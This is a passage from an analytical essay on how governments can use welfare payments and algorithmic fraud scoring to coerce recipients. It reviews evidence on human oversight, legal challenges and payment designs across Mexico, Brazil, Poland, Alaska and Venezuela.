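Lawmakers have often relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies of this kind. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some required that officials be free to depart from its advice, and others required officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with experiments on how people use such advice, and concluded that people are mostly unable to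 meet them. They tend to follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and they are poor at judging the quality of the advice.

Lack of time is part of the problem. The example fraud model described earlier flagged 11,400 claims. If a proper check takes an hour, the agency needs about seven full-time staff for a year to check them all. With two, each claim gets about 17 minutes, which is enough to read the score and the summary but not to ring an employer. Fear of blame also pushes reviewers to agree with the score. An official who clears a claim that turns out to be fraudulent has to explain the decision, whereas one who follows the score can point to the software.

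From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set up key parts of it without a proper basis in statute, and the system ended in 2019.

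Human review can limit the effect of an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused staff to see wrong risk scores for some reports of child neglect. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's report and the family's records, so they did not have to rely on the score alone.

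Green concluded that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that elected representatives or the public should then review the case for adopting the system. Otherwise, he argued, the person overseeing the system mainly takes the blame when it fails.

### What claimants need to see

If reviewers miss mistakes, claimants have to prove them. They often have a legal right to an explanation, but Stewart (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Beyond Explanation* that an explanation is not enough. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still cannot tell whether the score was right. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in areas including jobs, housing, credit and public benefits, and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system.

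| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Full access meant seeing a system's input data, its results, and either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant seeing results or patterns across many people. People with partial access did as well as those with full access because all six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms, which American law shields from liability for what users post. People therefore seldom needed the source code to win. Only four resolved cases involved a detailed explanation without evidence, and all four failed.

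Stewart says the difference does not show that access causes success. Lawyers tend to drop cases they cannot prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also coded every case alone, and only 11 resolved cases lacked access. In doubtful cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, but people who can do that are likely to win whether or not they had access.

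Stewart identifies three ways claimants used the evidence: checking that the system had the right facts, comparing their treatment with that of similar people, and changing an input to see whether the result changed. Bismillah Bee needed only the first, since her case depended on whose car the software had found. The comparison in Sweden and the reporters' experiments in Rotterdam exposed bias that no claimant could have seen in her own file.

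Claimants sometimes need to see the formula to challenge a decision. In Idaho, the state cut the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities, and officials refused to explain the calculation, calling it a trade secret. After a lawsuit in 2012, a judge made the state disclose it. The claimants' experts found that the formula's designers had thrown out two-thirds of their original records because of errors, and in 2016 the court ruled that the budgets violated due process.

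Stewart's one success without evidence came in California, after the state locked many people out of their unemployment benefits in 2021 while looking for fraud. Public anger and pressure from legislators got the claimants their accounts back. That route depends on a free press and on politicians who fear losing votes.

### Courts that cannot rule against the government

Every successful claimant so far had a judge who could rule against the state and officials who would obey the ruling. China also lets citizens sue an agency that fails to pay their Dibao, and a 2014 amendment to its law on suing the government explicitly mentions such payments. A family whose income an official has miscalculated may well win. But the Communist Party leads both the courts and the police, so a petitioner who complained that Dibao visits were a way to watch her would be asking one party-led body to condemn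 another.

Governments can also exempt certain decisions from court review. Kuwaiti law bars the administrative courts from ruling on nationality, which made it very hard for the people who lost their citizenship and benefits in 2014 to challenge those decisions.

Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the campaign of Hungary's ruling party had benefited from personal data that people gave the state when they registered for vaccines or applied for tax benefits. The GDPR, which binds Hungary as an EU member, forbids using data in this way. But national authorities and courts have to enforce it, and Human Rights Watch questioned whether Hungary's were independent enough to do so.

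Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the job centre scores in 2018, even though critics at home and in Brussels already regarded it as under the government's influence. But a previous government had introduced the scores, and the ruling party lost nothing by abandoning them. A claimant who lost her benefit for opposing that party could not have relied on the same court to protect her.

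## Designing payments that are hard to use as a threat

Courts mostly step in after an official has stopped a payment, but the people who design a payment can weaken the threat in advance. In the simple model given earlier, the threat of losing a payment depends on the chance that the government sees an act of disobedience (p), the chance that it then stops the payment (q) and how short of money that leaves the person (L). Each design choice below lowers at least one of these. Most also have drawbacks, such as higher spending, less convenience or weaker public support.

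### Fixed formulas and published rules

A published formula lowers q, because an official who wants to cut off one person has to break a rule that that person and their lawyer can read. Dropping conduct conditions also lowers p, because the agency no longer needs regular reports on what people do.

Mexico adopted an early version of this design in 1997. Its previous poverty fund had been better at winning votes for the ruling party, the PRI, than at reducing poverty. The new programme, Progresa, paid poor rural mothers about $35 a month on average, roughly a quarter of what their households otherwise lived on. Families had to send their children to school and go to medical check-ups, but politicians had little say over who got the money. The lower house of Congress approved the formula with the budget, a new agency bypassed the state governors, and budget decrees banned expansion in the six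 months before an election. According to *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O, 2013), everything that reached recipients carried a notice that no candidate could grant or withhold the benefit.

Brazil's Bolsa Família began in 2003 with similar protections. Town halls register families, but a national agency checks eligibility and pays straight into recipients' accounts, so few people need to believe a mayor who threatens to remove them. The government also publishes recipients' names every month, which makes it harder for a mayor to add his friends but also lets the whole town see who depends on the money. Hall, an early critic, wrote in *The Last Shall Be First* that politicians were shamelessly using the programme to win elections and that clientelism was spreading.

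Later research on local politics found something closer to the opposite. *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement* (Frey, 2019) compares towns that enrolled more or fewer families in Bolsa Família because of differences in federal health funding. Where the programme covered more people, sitting mayors had less of an advantage, stronger candidates ran, and parties known for trading favours for votes won less support.

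For *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence*, Phillips (2025) surveyed 1,881 people in 27 north-eastern towns in 2017 and compared recipients with similar people who had qualified but were still on the waiting list. About 79% of those waiting said they would refuse a hypothetical offer to buy their vote, compared with 94% of recipients. Yet recipients had voted for the sitting mayor about as often as those who were waiting.

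The difference in votes was between towns. Where coverage was ten percentage points higher, the odds of voting for the mayor were 65% lower among people without the benefit and 63% lower among those with it. Phillips suggests that opposing a mayor who hands out favours is risky if he is going to win anyway, so people do so only when they expect enough of their neighbours to join them. His estimate is too large to take literally. Coverage in the sample ranged from 18% to 64%, and the estimate implies that mayors at the top of that range would have received almost no votes. The towns probably differed in other ways too.

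Researchers disagree about whether such programmes win votes for the national government that runs them. De La O found that in the 2000 presidential election, turnout was about 7% higher and the PRI's vote share about 9% higher in villages randomly chosen to join Progresa early than in villages that joined later. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) corrected the data in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* and found no effect. Neither result suggests coercion, since people can vote for a government out of gratitude without fearing that it will stop their payments.

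The remaining conditions still gave politicians some influence. Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara (2020), in *The political economy of program enforcement*, studied the penalties that Bolsa Família imposes when children miss school. Enforcement was weaker before elections in towns where a mayor allied to the president could run again, partly because schools misreported attendance. This happened most where more pupils attended schools with politically connected heads. Politicians were using the condition to spare voters, and they could use the same power over school records to punish them.

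A good formula does not stop people from worrying that their payments will end. In May 2013, nearly a million people, mostly in the north-east, went to bank branches over one weekend because of a rumour that Bolsa Família was about to end.

### Mexico drops the conditions

Mexico's next programme should have been safer if conditions were the main problem. In early 2019 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replaced Progresa, by then called Prospera, with student grants that had no conduct conditions. He also opened the old-age pension to people who already had another pension, and the number of recipients rose from 5.1 million to 12.1 million.

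The government enrolled people through the "Servants of the Nation", about 20,000 federal employees whose ranks had grown out of the campaign volunteers of the president's party. They went door to door and reported through a chain of command to the president's office. Langston (2025), in *La centralización del clientelismo en México*, reports that some of them stood outside polling stations with lists of recipients and sent for those who had not yet voted. Others reportedly warned people that they could lose their benefits if the opposition won. Borges (2025), in *Populism Trumps Ideology*, describes similar calls and visits to teachers and pensioners before a recall vote in 2022. In surveys, the share of people who credited the payments to the president himself rose from 32% in 2020 to 55% in 2023.

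Much of this evidence comes from opposition parties' complaints, press reports and interviews with political operators, and neither study measures how many people lost a payment over a vote. Warning that a rival will abolish a pension is also an ordinary campaign tactic in most democracies. The warning becomes more like a threat when it comes from someone who enrolled the listener and knows where she lives. The new rules removed conditions on conduct, but they put a political workforce between the state and the recipient, which Progresa's designers had tried hard to avoid.

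The new grants also reached fewer of the poorest households. Prospera covered 52% of the bottom tenth in 2018, while the student grants covered less than a third in 2022.

### Paying until the dispute is over

An agency can keep paying benefits until a human reviewer has decided the case and any appeal has ended. This lowers q, and it lowers L for a claimant who wins, because she never goes months without money. The reviewer needs the time and documents to disagree with the software, since reviewers without them tend to approve its suggestions. If the state also bears the burden of proof, an official who wants to punish a critic has to produce evidence that convinces someone outside his office.

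Recipients of American food stamps and Medicaid who ask for a hearing in time can usually keep their benefits until the decision, but those who lose may have to repay what they received in the meantime. The risk of repayment discourages the people with the least money from appealing. An agency could ask for repayment only when the claimant had lied.

The cost is easier to judge with numbers. The example fraud model described earlier flagged 1,600 wrong claims and 9,800 correct ones. Suppose that every dispute lasts 26 weeks and each claim is worth €250 a week:

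wrong payments if the agency keeps paying: 1,600 × €250 × 26 = €10.4 million

money withheld from entitled people if it stops: 9,800 × €250 × 26 = €63.7 million

Some people would appeal only to keep receiving payments, but the agency could limit this by hearing cases faster. Because it would have to keep paying during appeals, the agency might also take longer to approve new claims, as Justice Black predicted in *Goldberg*. A deadline after which the agency must start paying provisionally would protect new applicants.

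The state could also owe a fixed sum, on top of the arrears, for every payment it wrongly stopped, so that false positives would cost the agency money. Experience in the Netherlands suggests that such penalties have limited effect when an agency lacks staff. Dutch judges normally attach a daily penalty to the deadlines they set for public bodies, but the agency compensating the childcare parents still missed most of those deadlines.

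### A paying body that knows little

If the agency that pays benefits has no links to the police, the immigration service or the election office, it is less likely to learn about disobedience, and those agencies cannot stop a payment themselves. The separation has to be in law because a new government can change a policy, as happened with the American policy of keeping Medicaid records from immigration agents.

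Software can make it harder to link a person's records across government. Austria gives each person a different code in each area of government, such as tax or health. Each code is calculated from a secret base number in a way that nobody can reverse, so a person's tax and health codes look unrelated. But the files also contain names and dates of birth, which software like Telangana's could match instead.

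A claimant can also prove that she qualifies without handing over her records. The tax office could issue a digitally signed statement that her income is below the limit. She would show it from her phone, and the benefits agency would check the signature without learning what she earned or who employed her. The EU's 2024 law on digital identity wallets calls for this kind of selective disclosure. Selective disclosure lowers p, but the agency still knows that she is poor and where to send the money. If she shows the same signed statement to several agencies, they can use the signature to link their files, so she needs a new statement each time. People without a smartphone need a paper version.

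Keeping records apart also makes benefits harder to claim. Norway can pay child benefit without an application only because the paying agency learns about the birth. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agency about the birth without giving it access to the hospital's records.

### Several ways to collect the money

If all benefits go through one card or one account, whoever controls it can cut a person off with a single order. A recipient who can choose between a bank deposit, a cheque and cash at a post office is harder to cut off. That choice would have helped some of the people affected by Canada's account freezes, but it does not protect a recipient if the agency itself takes them off the list.

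Whoever hands over cash can demand something in return, as with the Venezuelan food boxes. Before their Jharkhand experiment, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a trial in Andhra Pradesh and found that biometric smartcards made public payments faster and reduced theft by officials. The state did not refuse people who had no card, and the researchers found no loss of access. In Jharkhand, where the scan was compulsory, people without a registered number fared worse. Electronic payment therefore seems safest as the usual method, with an alternative run by a different office.

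### Published errors and outside audits

If an agency publishes how many payments it stops and how many it later restores, reprisals hidden among ordinary mistakes are more likely to be discovered, which lowers q.

Suppose 400 people on benefits sign a petition, and an official stops payments to 16 of them as punishment. If the agency normally stops 1% of payments a month, about four signers would have lost theirs anyway, so a total of 20 would stand out. If it normally stops 10%, about 40 would have lost theirs anyway, and chance could easily move that number by six or more in either direction. A total of 56 would look odd, but a lawyer would struggle to prove retaliation with it.

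Someone outside the government has to compare how it treats people who signed a petition with how it treats people who didn't, and for that they need the signers' names. Economists could do this in Venezuela only because Chávez's government had itself circulated the list of people who signed the petition to recall him. Elsewhere, a union could ask its members, or a newspaper its readers, to report stopped payments.

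There is good evidence that outside audits change how officials behave. Brazil began choosing towns for federal audits by lottery in 2003, and Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. But audits depend on the auditor continuing to exist, and in 2024 Mexican legislators voted to abolish the country's independent council for evaluating social policy, which had documented problems with the new grants.

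### Water tanks and other income

A family with other income, or with assets that supply what it needs, has less to lose, so its L is lower. The best test is the trial by Bobonis and colleagues in the dry interior of north-eastern Brazil, where people often ask local politicians for water, medicine or medical treatment. The researchers worked with a charity that builds concrete tanks, each holding up to 16,000 litres of rain from the roof. They located 1,308 rural households without reliable drinking water, in 425 small clusters of neighbours. They picked 189 clusters, containing 615 households, by lottery to receive tanks, and politicians had no part in the choice.

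Among people not assigned a tank, about 18% asked a politician for a private favour in a given year. The tanks lowered that share by 3.0 percentage points, or 17%. The fall was nearly as large when the researchers left out requests for water. The overall fall came entirely from people likely to have a standing exchange with a politician, judged by whether they had talked to one at least monthly before the campaign. Among them, the share asking for favours fell by 10.9 points.

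The ballot was secret, but Brazil publishes vote totals for each voting machine. The researchers asked people which machine they used, then checked whether mayors did worse on machines that happened to serve more people from the tank group. They estimated that a tank made a person about 10 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. This estimate depends on assumptions about how many relatives and neighbours each tank influenced.

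Government programmes later gave tanks to many of the other households. By the end of 2013, 91% of the chosen households and 65% of the rest had one, so the trial probably understates a tank's effect. Three other researchers reproduced the main results in 2023 but questioned how the team had identified people with political ties. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues replied in *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* that the result holds under a stricter definition.

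The water tanks cost about $1,000 each, and no official can shut one off remotely. But owners in dry areas still rely on water trucks to fill them, so they still depend on whoever sends the trucks. Money in a bank account offers weaker protection, since the government can freeze it along with the benefit.

### Fraud, cost and voters who want conditions

The risk of fraud is a common objection to payments with few checks. Such payments remove some opportunities for fraud, because nobody can lie about their income to a programme that never asks about it, but others remain. In 2026 a man from Philadelphia was sentenced to 18 months in prison for using stolen identities to claim Alaska's dividend. A programme that must test incomes can closely check a random sample of claims and keep paying during the checks.

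Cost is the more serious objection. Bolsa Família reaches about 22% of Brazilian households, so paying every household the same amount would cost about four and a half times as much. A government can take much of this back from better-off people through income tax. Officials would then check the incomes of people who can live without the payment, and a mistake would lead to a tax bill instead of a lost payment. But the tax office would need to know what better-off people earn, which is hard in many countries where clientelism is common because much of the economy is informal.

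Voters also like conditions, especially ones that concern children. A programme can keep a condition but respond less harshly when a family breaks it. Borges notes that Brazil treated missed school as a sign that a family was struggling and sent warnings and social workers, whereas Mexico's Prospera programme stopped payments at once. Officials can learn little about a parent's politics from a school attendance record, so a government seeking obedience gains less from this condition than from one that requires regular meetings with an official. Some voters will still call such a programme too lenient. Jair Bolsonaro, a long-standing critic of Brazil's programme, claimed without evidence during his 2018 presidential campaign that 30% of recipients under-reported their income.

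### A ruler who can change any rule

Progresa lasted about two decades under presidents from two parties, and López Obrador abolished it two months into his term. In Brazil, the constitution capped public spending and the law banned changes to social programmes in an election year, but Bolsonaro bypassed both limits before the 2022 election. By polling day the payment was two and a half times as generous in real terms as when he took office and covered nearly 50% more households, but he still lost the election.

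Bolsonaro had also found a way to disadvantage opponents without breaking the formula. Bolsa Família was not a legal entitlement, so families who qualified could wait months for a place, and the government could decide which regions to serve first. Borges concludes that cuts in Bolsonaro's first year targeted the north-east, where the opposition was strong. In January 2020 the region reportedly received about 3% of new places. Making the benefit a legal right for every family that qualified would have removed this discretion.

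Constitutions can partly protect payments. Mexico's has guaranteed grants to students since 2020 and forbids future governments to cut their real value, but the president's employees still enrolled recipients in his name. No clause will restrain a ruler who controls both the legislature and the courts, though the protections in this section can still delay him and force him to act openly. López Obrador had to abolish a programme, hire thousands of people and run his own census, which reporters and researchers could see. A ruler who inherited Venezuela's Patria system would only need to change some settings.

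### Alaska's dividend and Patria

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a public investment fund worth $91.9 billion according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Applicants must have lived in the state for the whole previous year and intend to stay. The rules exclude people who spent that year in prison for a felony, but eligibility does not depend on income or work.

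| Design choice | What it lowers | Alaska's dividend | Venezuela's Patria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, few conditions | p and q | Passes on who qualifies, fails on the amount | Fails: no clear public criteria for bonuses |
| Payment during a dispute | q and L | Fails: a refused applicant waits for the appeal | Fails: no published rule to appeal under |
| Separate paying body | p and q | Mostly passes: the revenue department pays | Fails: the web address belongs to the ruling party |
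| Proof of only what is needed | p | Mostly passes: residence, absences and criminal record | Fails: surveys of income and purchases, records of relatives |
| Several payment channels | q | Passes: bank deposit or cheque | Fails: bonuses arrive in the platform's own wallet |
| Published errors and audits | q | Mostly passes: public accounts and a legislative auditor | Fails: no published figures on refusals |
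| Other income | L | Passes for most people | Fails for the poorest |

Alaska could keep its dividend more separate from elections. In 2016 its voters approved a measure under which the dividend office passes applicants' details to the election office, so that eligible people can join the voter roll. This links the payment to the election office, even though it was meant to help people vote.

The dividend's main weakness is that politicians choose its size. A formula in state law used to set it, until the governor vetoed about half the money in 2016 and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that he could. The legislature set the 2026 payment at $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs (Office of the Alaska Governor, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley, a campaigner against the cuts, estimates in *The Friday column* (2026) that the formula would have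 paid roughly $3,900. Paying that to 600,000 people would cost about $2.3 billion. The fund sent the state $3.8 billion in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, so a full dividend would compete with schools and roads for money.

Alaska's legislators can cut everyone's dividend but have no ready way to cut one critic's. A general cut is also visible to nearly 600,000 people at once, and candidates campaign on it. There is no known case of an Alaskan losing the dividend because of their politics.

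Withholding Alaska's dividend of $1,200 a year, or $100 a month, would be a weak threat in any case. White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, cites an Anchorage financial adviser who suggests spending a third, saving a third and splurging the rest. The dividend matters more to a family of six that receives $7,200 and lives in a village with few paid jobs. If the payment were large enough to live on, Alaska's weak protection during appeals would be a much more serious problem.

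Patria fails nearly every test, but unlike the food boxes, it pays people directly, without a neighbour who could keep the money or demand a favour for it. Venezuela's interim government could fix much of the rest without new software by publishing the criteria for each bonus, moving the site to a state address, deleting the records of people who never signed up and letting recipients collect their money elsewhere. It would also have to stop party workers from scanning cards at polling stations.

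Alaska has independent courts and competitive elections, and most Alaskans earn wages, so comparing it with Venezuela cannot show how well Alaska's payment design would hold up under a ruler like Maduro.
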